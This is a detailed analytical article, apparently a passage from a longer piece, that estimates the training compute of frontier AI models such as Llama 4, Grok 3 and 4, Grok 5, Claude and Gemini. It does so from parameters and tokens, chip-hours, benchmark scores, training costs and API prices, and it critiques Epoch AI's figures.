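If Meta did stop early, Epoch's estimate of 5.2e25 FLOP could overstate what Behemoth used. But pretraining was probably complete or nearly so when Meta announced the model, because the company already had benchmark results and described post-training in detail, including how it had cut 95% of the examples of good answers to keep only the best ones. The phrase "still training" may well have referred to reinforcement learning. Epoch's estimate is preliminary, but there is little to replace it with in the absence of a technical report.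 The European Open Source AI Index found neither a preprint nor a peer-reviewed paper on Llama 4.

Meta's disclosures about the released models were good by industry standards but less than some researchers ask for. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index that rates AI developers' openness, gave Meta a point for publishing the size of Llama 4's training data. It gave no point for compute, because Meta reported chip-hours instead of FLOP, or for the duration of the run, because Meta didn't say how many days it took.

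Axios reported in April 2026 that Meta had launched Muse Spark, which replaced Llama 4 as the company's flagship. The download page also lists Muse Spark 1.1, Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer, but gives no training compute for any of them. Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model, according to the Hindustan Times, so anyone can download its parameters and count them. The formula also needs the number of training tokens, which can't be determined from the weights.

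### Known models as a guide to closed ones

Epoch counts the compute of several other models from their parameters and data. The largest are listed here with Meta's, along with some smaller ones that Epoch uses to test its other methods:

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2e25 (preliminary) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8e25 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5e25 |
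| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8e25 |
| GLM-4 (0116) | Zhipu AI | 1.2e25 |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1e25 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Alibaba | 7.9e24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 4.1e24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3e24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 2.2e24 |

The figures for Scout, Maverick and DeepSeek V3 come directly from the formula. The V3 calculation uses 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* gives those parameter counts for R1, which has the same base model. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Behemoth used about 16 times as many chips and about 16 times as much compute.

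Public weights alone are not enough to put a model in this table. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2, but Epoch still had to estimate its training compute (2.1e25 FLOP) from details of the training cluster, information about an earlier Mistral model, and benchmark scores. Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus is also missing from the table. Epoch could count operations for the earlier GLM-4, but had to infer the figure for GLM-4-Plus (3.6e25 FLOP) from benchmark scores alone.

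Models with known compute are useful for estimating the compute of closed models, mainly because they show how compute relates to test scores. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the compute of one known model at a time and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Llama 3.1 405B.

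Llama 4 shows why estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores can be so far off. Before post-training, Maverick scored 85.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 85.2% for Llama 3.1 405B. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 61.2% against 53.5%. Maverick used about a seventeenth of the compute, though its training also drew on Behemoth. An estimate based only on these scores, with Llama 3.1 as the reference, would have put Maverick at 3.8e25 FLOP or more. Scores can also mislead within a single family. Scout took 1.8 times as much compute as Maverick but did worse on all seven tests that Meta ran on both models before post-training.

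Comparisons work better between models of the same generation. Meta claimed that Maverick matched DeepSeek V3 on reasoning and coding, and their training compute differs by a factor of only 1.5. But outsiders don't know whether the developer of a closed model is as efficient as DeepSeek.

If a closed developer used as many tokens as the open model Scout, 40 trillion, a pretraining run of 1e26 FLOP would need about 420 billion active parameters, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B. With DeepSeek V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, it would need 1.1 trillion. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of a closed model's size, because models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of data. The European Commission gives a worked example of a language model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than the amount usually attributed to Behemoth.

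None of the models in the table reached 1e26 FLOP, unless Behemoth trained on its data twice. Epoch called Behemoth the largest model whose training details it knew, at a time when it estimated that the largest run, Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. For models as large as Grok 4, outsiders have no parameter or token counts to multiply, so they have to estimate compute from the chips.

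## Multiplying chips by time: Grok 3 and Grok 4 on the Colossus cluster

An estimate from hardware multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe this formula as the alternative to counting operations. It works well when a developer reports its chip time, as Meta did for Llama 2, so outsiders have to assume only the utilisation.

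For the largest recent runs, outsiders usually have to guess the duration too, and sometimes the number of chips. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, is one of the easier cases because it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at a known site, the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and its executives talk freely about the hardware. But their statements are imprecise, and are consistent with compute totals that differ by half or more.

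### Colossus from 100,000 to 200,000 chips

In September 2024, Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online at Colossus in 122 days (Fortune, 2024). He planned to double the cluster within a few months, and 50,000 of the new chips would be H200s. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but does the same number of operations per second, so Fortune was wrong to call it roughly twice as powerful, at least for training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts the enlarged cluster at 2.0e20 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, equal to 200,000 H100s. It estimates that the hardware cost $7 billion and needed about 300 MW.

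The arrival date of the second 100,000 chips is less clear. Buntz (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* that the cluster had roughly 200,000 chips when Grok 3 came out in February 2025, and Pilz and colleagues used the same number for March. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), xAI said the count passed 200,000 in May. The date matters because chips that arrived early enough could have been used to train Grok 3.

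xAI described that run mostly by comparison with Grok 2, its main model of 2024. Musk wrote that pretraining had finished "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", a post that Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* took to refer to the 100,000 H100s. At the launch, xAI's researchers spoke of 10 to 15 times more compute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Buntz heard the same presentation differently. In his account, 10 and 15 were how many times more powerful Colossus was than xAI's previous supercomputer. A cluster that is 15 times faster does 15 times the compute only if it runs for as long and as efficiently as the old one.

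### Two totals for Grok 3

A simple estimate of Grok 3's training compute assumes that the first 100,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% utilisation. The chips' combined peak speed is 9.89e19 FLOP/s in BF16, and multiplying this by 7.8 million seconds (90 days) and by 40% gives 3.1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is about 50% higher, at 4.6e26 FLOP. In November 2026 Epoch AI still listed that figure and classed it as high-precision.

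Both totals agree with what xAI said. Epoch puts Grok 2 at 3.0e25 FLOP, so ten times that is 3.0e26 and fifteen times that is 4.5e26. This is a weak check, because the Grok 2 figure also rests on statements by Musk and xAI. If that figure is too high, so is any Grok 3 estimate scaled up from it.

Changing any one of the three uncertain factors by half is enough to get from one total to the other:

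| Chips | Days | Utilisation (of BF16 peak) | H100-hours | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 | 40% | 216 million | 3.1e26 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 90 | 60% | 216 million | 4.6e26 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 135 | 40% | 324 million | 4.6e26 FLOP |
| 150,000 | 90 | 40% | 324 million | 4.6e26 FLOP |

A run of 135 days is possible but tight. If it began as soon as Colossus came online at the start of September, it would have ended in mid-January, leaving xAI about a month for post-training before the launch on 17 February. The cluster also had problems at first. Buntz mentions mismatched firmware, cable faults and transistors flipped by cosmic rays.

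An average of 150,000 chips over the whole run is less plausible, since xAI started with 100,000. But some of the later chips may have joined partway through, so a slightly longer run and a slightly larger cluster could together explain some of the difference.

That leaves utilisation, for which there is some evidence. Buntz, citing Wikipedia, gives a reported total of around 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, which is 83 days on 100,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those hours produce 2.8e26 FLOP. Epoch's figure of 4.6e26 would require 65%. Buntz also lists chip-hours for two models whose compute outsiders can calculate from parameters and tokens. Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million H100-hours for 3.8e25 FLOP, a utilisation of 34%. DeepSeek V3 took 2.8 million hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed, for 3.3e24 FLOP, or 33%. Llama 4 Behemoth reached 39%, and Scout and Maverick were well below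 that. Utilisation of 60% or more of BF16 peak would therefore be much higher than in any of the five large runs where it can be calculated.

xAI could have reached it by training in FP8, because 65% of the BF16 peak is only 32% of the FP8 peak. But Meta trained Behemoth in FP8 and got 20%.

The size of the model gives another check, though a rough one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that Musk told an investment conference Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That puts Grok 3 at 3 trillion, but he did not say how many are active. If the share was about 14%, as in Behemoth, Grok 3 had some 430 billion active parameters, and 3.1e26 FLOP would mean training on about 120 trillion tokens. A total of 4.6e26 FLOP would mean nearly 180 trillion tokens, six times Behemoth's likely 30 trillion. Either xAI made a larger share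 of the parameters active, or it used a very large amount of data, possibly with repeats.

The evidence favours a figure nearer 3e26, mainly because it requires no unusual efficiency. A value of 4.6e26 would not be surprising, but the difference is small next to the threefold margin of Epoch's Confident grade. Even at 3.1e26, Grok 3 used eight times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The high-precision label looks generous, because it puts Grok 3 in the same class as models whose developers published both parameters and tokens.

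### Grok 4's hours and operations

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5e26 FLOP. In a separate study of the resources that went into the model, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours. That is 51 days on 200,000 chips, or 102 days on 100,000.

The two estimates imply a high utilisation. At peak BF16 speed, 246 million H100-hours would produce 8.8e26 FLOP, so 5e26 is 57% of peak. Epoch rounds the 5e26, so the share could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. At a more typical utilisation of 30–50%, the same hours would produce 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP.

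Epoch does not state the utilisation in its account of Grok 4. It started from known details of Grok 3's training resources, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and relied largely on xAI's public statements, which it says "are often vague". If Epoch used the same 57% for Grok 3, its 4.6e26 FLOP would correspond to 226 million H100-hours, or 94 days on 100,000 chips, which is almost exactly the three months in the simple calculation. Epoch's figure is therefore probably 4.6e26 rather than 3.1e26 because it assumed nearly 60% utilisation of BF16 peak, or about 30% of FP8 peak.

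### Energy and cost

Epoch's energy estimate starts from the same 246 million hours and multiplies them by four factors:

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power of one H100 | 700 W | 172 GWh |
| Servers, switches and other equipment | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and power conversion | × 1.2 | 420 GWh |
| Average draw as a share of the maximum | × 0.75 | 315 GWh |

Epoch reports 310 GWh, about as much as 31 large wind turbines generate in a year. It evidently kept the unrounded 315 GWh for its other results, since multiplying that by the 0.49 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour it assumes for gas turbines gives its figure of 154,000 tons. The power implied for the full cluster of 200,000 chips also looks right. The same factors give a maximum of 341 MW and an average of 256 MW, while Pilz and colleagues estimated 300 MW and Musk cited 250 MW at the Grok 3 launch.

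The overheads are the least certain part of the calculation. For its model database, Epoch AI uses 1.82 for the servers and 1.08 for cooling and conversion, instead of 2.03 and 1.2. Those values would cut Grok 4's energy to about 254 GWh.

Epoch estimated the cost in two ways, first as the cost of renting the chips. It assumed a rate of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. The middle of that range, about $2.04, gives $503 million, while Epoch's median estimate is $490 million, or $1.99 an hour.

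The other method treats xAI as the chips' owner and adds the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity. At the middle of Epoch's range of $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, 310 GWh costs about $39 million, which leaves $450 million for the hardware, or $1.83 per chip-hour. Pilz and colleagues' figure of $7 billion for 200,000 chips is $35,000 a chip. At $1.83 an hour, a chip would lose its whole value in 2.2 years of constant use, which is fast but reasonable when each new generation does so much more computation per dollar.

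The second method also gives $490 million, so Epoch's rental price is consistent with the cost of owning the chips. This agreement doesn't confirm the number of hours, because both calculations use the same number. The rental price is less certain than Epoch's narrow range suggests. A later Epoch study, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), used $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar chips. At those prices, 246 million hours cost between $370 million and $740 million.

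These figures understate the cost of developing Grok 4 because they leave out the experiments. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for between 10% and 23% of spending on research compute at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

### Equal chip time, fewer operations

xAI's announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), attributes the model's gains to reinforcement learning. xAI said it ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on all 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute it had used before. It described no new pretraining for Grok 4. According to Musk, Grok 3 and Grok 4 have the same number of parameters, so xAI may have built Grok 4 on Grok 3's base model. In that case, Epoch's rule for variants of a base model would seem to count the two models as a single training run.

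xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. At the Grok 4 launch, Musk claimed "100 times more training than Grok 2", R&D World reported. Taken literally, that would be 3e27 FLOP, more than xAI could have done. All 200,000 chips running at full BF16 speed for the entire 142 days between the Grok 3 and Grok 4 launches would have produced 2.4e27 FLOP, and adding Grok 3's own compute still leaves the total short of 3e27. Musk was probably multiplying a tenfold increase in pretraining from Grok 2 to Grok 3 by a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Because these are increases in different kinds of training, their product is not the growth of the whole run.

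xAI's phrase "pretraining scale" could mean that reinforcement learning took as many operations as pretraining, or that it took as much chip time. The two are very different because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its attempts at each task, and it writes each attempt one token at a time. For each new token, the chips read the active parameters and the stored results for all earlier tokens from memory but do relatively little arithmetic with them, so they spend most of the time waiting for memory. A very large model makes this worse. At one byte per parameter, 3 trillion parameters fill 3 terabytes, and a server with eight H100s holds 640 gigabytes, so each copy of Grok 4 would need at least five such servers passing results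 to one another for every token.

Denain and Wu assumed lower chip utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining when they converted FLOP into chip time. They used 15–35% for pretraining, and for reinforcement learning they used 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At the geometric midpoint of each range, a chip does 2.3 times fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning by the main text's figures, and 7 times fewer by the appendix's. xAI's prices suggest a ratio in between. The company charged $3 per million tokens for text that Grok 4 reads and $15 for text that it writes. Reading text is similar to pretraining and writing it is similar to reinforcement learning, so a chip may take about five times as long per written token. Prices also include profit margins, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

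The table shows Grok 4's total under each reading, starting from either estimate of Grok 3's compute and treating all of it as pretraining:

| Reading of "pretraining scale" | Total if pretraining took 3.1e26 FLOP | Total if pretraining took 4.6e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Equal operations | 6.2e26 | 9.2e26 |
| Equal chip time, 2.3 times fewer operations per hour | 4.4e26 | 6.6e26 |
| Equal chip time, 7 times fewer operations per hour | 3.5e26 | 5.2e26 |

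Equal chip time is the more natural reading. Companies plan and pay for chips by the hour, and 216 million H100-hours of reinforcement learning would have occupied the full cluster for only 45 days. Matching the number of operations would have taken between about 100 days and 11 months, and only the low end of that range fits between the two launches. Epoch's estimate of 5e26 is within the range for equal chip time, so it is a reasonable central figure even if it is based on too high a utilisation.

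If pretraining took about 216 million H100-hours and reinforcement learning took the same, the total is 432 million H100-hours, not 246 million. Energy and cost would rise in proportion, to about 540 GWh and $860 million, while the FLOP might well be below 5e26. Epoch's figures for Grok 4 differ little from those for Grok 3, which suggests that Epoch assigned reinforcement learning a much smaller share of the chip time than xAI's claim implies.

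xAI also credited new infrastructure and algorithms with making its training six times more compute-efficient. If any of its "ten times more" comparisons count that improvement as extra compute, the number of operations grew by less than ten times. The company did not say how it counted.

### Grok 4.5 to Grok 5 on Colossus 2

xAI and Musk have talked about parameters and dates for the Grok models after Grok 4, but have said little about chip time. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since concentrated its training at Colossus 2, a newer and larger site that spans Memphis and neighbouring Southaven, Mississippi.

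In April, Musk listed seven models in training on Colossus 2, according to Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog that follows his statements. One was an image generator, and the other six were language models, two with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion. In late May he said that V9-Medium, which has 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training except for reinforcement learning, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). V9-Medium probably became Grok 4.5. Its predecessor, V8, had about 0.5 trillion parameters, a sixth of the size Musk gave for Grok 3 and Grok 4.

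These are total parameter counts, so they can't establish the training compute, which depends on how many parameters are active. Open models give a rough range for the active share, about 5.5% in DeepSeek V3 and about 14% in Behemoth. At those shares, pretraining a model of 1.5 trillion parameters on Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens would take between 1.5e25 and 3.9e25 FLOP, about a tenth of Grok 3's compute or less. To reach 3.1e26 at Behemoth's share, xAI would have had to train V9-Medium on some 240 trillion tokens. So Grok 4.5, and the 4.6 and 4.7 releases after it, may have used less pretraining compute than Grok 3, even though xAI trained them at a much larger site. Extensive reinforcement learning could have made up the difference, but xAI has not disclosed how much it did.

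Grok 5 is the most likely candidate for a larger run. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), published by a company that resells access to AI models, reports that xAI confirmed in January 2026 that the model was in training, and that a SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator named Colossus II as the training platform. If Grok 5 has the 6 trillion parameters Musk cited, with the same share active as in Behemoth and the same 30 trillion training tokens, pretraining would take 1.6e26 FLOP. Four times the tokens would bring the total to 6e26, more than the estimate for Grok 4. The release has slipped more than once. Musk said at the investment conference that it was scheduled for early 2026, and in August 2026 he said it would come before the end of the year. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reported that on 10 November he said Grok 5 should beat a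 rival model within "2 or 3 months", while Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and was still in reinforcement learning.

On 31 October, Musk said that Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of the year. Three of its buildings would each hold 220,000 chips for training, and a fourth would hold about 200,000 for serving users. As Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam* pointed out, all of this came from his posts, and the dates were targets. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* adds a further building with 330,000 chips, bringing the total to 1.19 million. It also notes that when Colossus 2 opened in January 2026, Musk spoke of 1 GW of capacity, but satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for only 350 MW.

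Outside estimates of the site have since risen to match some of these claims. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in September Epoch put the whole Colossus campus at 1.29 GW of computing equipment and 670,000 chips. By early November Epoch rated Colossus 2 the largest AI data centre in the world, equal to about 1.11 million H100s, according to the Russian news report *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026).

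At 40% utilisation, 1.11 million H100s would do 3.4e27 FLOP in 90 days, about seven times the estimate for Grok 4. A tenth of those chips would do 3.4e26 FLOP in the same time, roughly what Grok 3 took. Where Grok 5 falls between these two figures depends on how much of Colossus 2 it has had to itself, and for how long. In April, Musk listed seven models sharing the site, and Epoch AI noted in September that SpaceX now rents some of the site's capacity to Anthropic and Google.

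## Inferring compute from cost, price and test scores: Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google publish even less about their training runs than xAI does. Neither has disclosed the parameters, training tokens or chip-hours of its leading models, or has an executive who talks about clusters as freely as Musk. Outsiders therefore estimate training compute from a model's test scores, a remark about its cost, the price customers pay to use it, and the number of chips the company probably had.

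### Reading compute off test scores

For benchmark imputation, Epoch AI collects published scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), both for models whose compute it knows and for models whose compute it wants to estimate. For each test, it then fits a sigmoid to the known models' scores. This S-shaped curve is nearly flat for models too small to do better than guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again as scores approach the maximum.

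Epoch doesn't print its equation, but in its simplest form a sigmoid is:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here s is the share of questions a model gets right, x is the logarithm of its training compute, m is the value of x at which it gets half of them right, and k sets how steep the curve is. To estimate compute from a score, Epoch has to read the curve in reverse:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

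Easy tests are of little use for estimating compute. Under the second equation, one extra percentage point raises the estimate of x about five times as much at a score of 95% as at 50%. Once the best models score close to 100% on a test, a few badly worded questions can change the compute estimate more than a real difference in training would.

Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because it expected closed models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to be even more efficient. It then estimates compute separately from each test and takes the median, so a single odd score has little influence.

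When Epoch checked the method by leaving known models out of the fit, the results included these:

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the smaller Llama 3 models also left out | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2x too high |

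The mean error of 2.2x is the unweighted average of only seven such factors, four of them for Llama 3 models. The last two rows are for the same model, whose estimate rose by a factor of 1.8 when Epoch removed smaller models from the same family.

The error for closed models could easily be larger. None of the models in the test used more than 3.8e25 FLOP, so Epoch has to extrapolate for larger ones. All of them came from developers that publish their methods, so the test can't measure the error for a closed developer that gets more capability from the same compute.

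Epoch estimates that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6e25 FLOP to train. An average error of 2.2x in either direction gives a range of 7e24 to 3.5e25, which includes the EU's legal threshold of 1e25. Epoch lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, but it can't confidently rule out that they exceed it.

Benchmark imputation doesn't work for reasoning models, so Epoch doesn't use it for them. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can raise a model's score by letting it write for longer. A curve fitted to models that answer immediately would attribute that gain to extra training compute.

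### Converting a cost into operations

A remark about cost can replace test scores. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Dividing a cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying by the operations a chip does in an hour gives the compute. The table does this for H100s in BF16, using the range of rental prices that Denain and Wu used and the usual range of utilisation:

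| Training cost | Price per H100-hour | Utilisation | H100-hours | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3.00 | 30% | 10 million | 1.1e25 FLOP |
| $30 million | $2.00 | 40% | 15 million | 2.1e25 FLOP |
| $50 million | $2.00 | 40% | 25 million | 3.6e25 FLOP |
| $90 million | $2.00 | 40% | 45 million | 6.4e25 FLOP |
| $90 million | $1.50 | 50% | 60 million | 1.1e26 FLOP |

Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4e25 FLOP in training, close to the geometric middle of its range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. That range is almost the same as the table's, but Epoch doesn't give the prices or utilisation it assumed, so the match may be partly luck. The range is wide mostly because "a few tens of millions" could mean $30 million or $90 million.

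The phrase also doesn't specify whether the money paid for the final run alone or for the experiments before it as well. Anthropic may not have paid market prices, either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google both invest in the company and sell it computing power. If Anthropic paid less than $2 for the equivalent of an H100-hour, the same cost would buy more compute.

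Epoch estimates from test scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6e25 FLOP to train, which would cost about $51 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation. This roughly agrees with the statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the model cost "a few $10M's to train", though both figures are loose. He also said it "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". That makes the estimate from test scores more credible, because it rules out help from a larger model, which Maverick had from Behemoth.

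Epoch also used cost to estimate Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1e25 FLOP, combining what was known about the training cost with the rates of the cloud provider Scaleway. Training cost is useful for estimating the compute of reasoning models too, because it doesn't depend on how long the model writes before it answers. But companies rarely disclose it, and Epoch has no cost figure for any Gemini model or for Claude 4.

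### Epoch's figures for Claude and Gemini

Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP includes nine Claude and Gemini models:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6e25 | Low-precision | Test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | Low-precision | Test scores, remark about cost |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 (1.1e25–1.0e26) | Low-precision | Remark about cost |
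| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0e25 | Speculative | Comparison with 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 (5e25–2e26) | Speculative | Comparison with 3.5 Sonnet |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | Low-precision | Test scores and hardware details |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6e25 | Low-precision | Test scores |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | none | Speculative | Test scores and Google's resources |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | Speculative | Test scores and Google's resources |

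The Claude 4 figures are the weakest numerical estimates in the table. Epoch reasoned that 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, almost certainly took more. It therefore estimated 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP for Opus 4. The listed figure of 1.5e26 is above the geometric mean of that range, which is 1e26. Epoch adds that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to Grok 3, but its own figure for Grok 3, 4.6e26, is more than twice the top of the Opus 4 range.

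In the table, Gemini 1.5 Pro has about a third of the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. This does not establish that Google cut its training compute between the two, because a factor of three is within the method's 90% interval for a single estimate. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is somewhat better because Epoch could compare the test scores with some known details of Google's hardware.

Gemini 2.0 Pro has no figure because it came out later than the models Epoch used for the fit. Epoch's work on run lengths uses a central estimate of threefold algorithmic improvement per year. At that rate, a model a year newer than the reference models needs only a third of their compute for the same score, so imputation would overestimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute by a factor of three. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no figure because it reasons at length before answering. Epoch lists both models because of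 their quality and Google's supply of chips, but this evidence supports only a lower limit of roughly 1e25 FLOP.

Outsiders have even less to go on for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Both came long after the models in Epoch's fit, and Google has given no compute figure for either. Google's chip supply is too large to put a useful upper limit on their training compute. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips (TPUs), doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But Google also uses its chips for widely used products and provides some to Anthropic, so an estimate based on chip supply would depend on a guess about the share used for one training run.

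### Claude Mythos and the chips Anthropic had

In 2026 Anthropic began offering models priced above its Opus line. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners that defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 is the generally available version, with extra safeguards. According to their system card, the two have the same weights, so they came from one training run. Anthropic describes the training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, but gives no token count.

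The usual outside estimate for Mythos is about 1.3e27 FLOP of pretraining, and it starts from electricity. A leading AI company had perhaps 1–2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Suppose Anthropic gave 300 MW of that to pretraining Mythos. This would power about 200,000 H100s, or about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, and either cluster has a peak speed of about 4e20 FLOP/s in FP8. Three months is about 8 million seconds, so at 40% utilisation the run would be:

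4e20 × 8,000,000 × 0.4 = 1.3e27 FLOP

Another outside guess is about 1e27, but it is also based on Anthropic's overall chip supply, so it adds little independent confirmation.

Every number in this calculation is an assumption, and the utilisation is probably the most generous one. Getting 40% of FP8 peak means about 790 trillion useful FLOP/s from each H100, twice the 390 trillion that Meta got when it pretrained Behemoth in FP8. At Behemoth's speed, the same 200,000 chips would do 6.2e26 FLOP in three months, only a little more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. At Scout's speed they would do 3.6e26. One argument for the higher figure is that Nvidia's newest chips favour FP8 even more strongly, which suggests that large developers have learned to use it well. This inference is reasonable for the industry but isn't evidence about Anthropic.

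The power is almost as uncertain. Using 300 MW out of 1–2 GW would mean that Anthropic gave Mythos 15–30% of its power capacity while also serving customers and running experiments. Half that share would halve the compute. The timing fits, though. Anthropic decided on 24 February 2026 to use an early version, Mythos Preview, internally, so most of the run probably took place in late 2025, on the chips it had then.

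### Working back from the price

Prices give a rough check on a model's size, and therefore on its compute. To read one token, a model needs about two FLOP per active parameter. A company that charges P dollars per million tokens of input and keeps a gross margin of g spends P × (1 − g) dollars on reading them. If a chip-hour costs r dollars and provides F FLOP, then:

active parameters = P × (1 − g) × F / (r × 2,000,000)

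A forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, worked in the other direction, from guessed model sizes to profit margins. It used guesses of 1.3 trillion active parameters for Mythos 5 and 650 billion for Opus 4.8, estimated the cost of serving each, and compared that with Anthropic's prices. The implied gross margins were 83–89%, which the post considered reasonable. Both size guesses are far above the roughly 50 billion active parameters of most open-weight models.

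The guess of 1.3 trillion active parameters follows from the 1.3e27 estimate if Anthropic trained on about 120 tokens per active parameter. That ratio comes from research on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Llama 3.1 405B, in which every parameter is active, had about 39 tokens per parameter, and experiments suggest that the best ratio is about three times higher when only one parameter in eight is active. With N active parameters, the compute is then 6 × N × 120N, or 720N², and setting this equal to 1.3e27 gives N = 1.3 trillion. So a plausible margin shows only that Anthropic could afford to serve a model this big at its prices, not that the model is this big.

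Working backwards from the price shows how little it settles. Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens. The table assumes $2 per H100-hour and 40% of FP8 peak, and calculates the training compute both for the 40 trillion tokens Meta used for Scout and for 120 tokens per active parameter:

| Assumed gross margin | Active parameters | Compute with 40 trillion tokens | Compute with 120 tokens per parameter |
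|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 trillion | 5.1e26 FLOP | 3.3e27 FLOP |
| 85% | 1.1 trillion | 2.6e26 FLOP | 8.2e26 FLOP |
| 90% | 0.7 trillion | 1.7e26 FLOP | 3.7e26 FLOP |

With the price and hardware held fixed, the highest result is almost 20 times the lowest. The ratio of training tokens to active parameters is especially hard to guess. It was about 100 for Behemoth (if it trained on 30 trillion tokens), 400 for DeepSeek V3 and more than 2,300 for Scout.

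The same problem appears with Opus. The forum post assumes that Opus 4.8 has the same base model as Opus 4. At 120 tokens per parameter, a model with 650 billion active parameters would take 3.0e26 FLOP to train, twice Epoch's estimate for Opus 4 and above the top of its range. But if Anthropic trained the model on 38 trillion tokens, the compute would be 1.5e26 FLOP, which matches Epoch's estimate. Anthropic has published nothing that shows which compute figure is closer.

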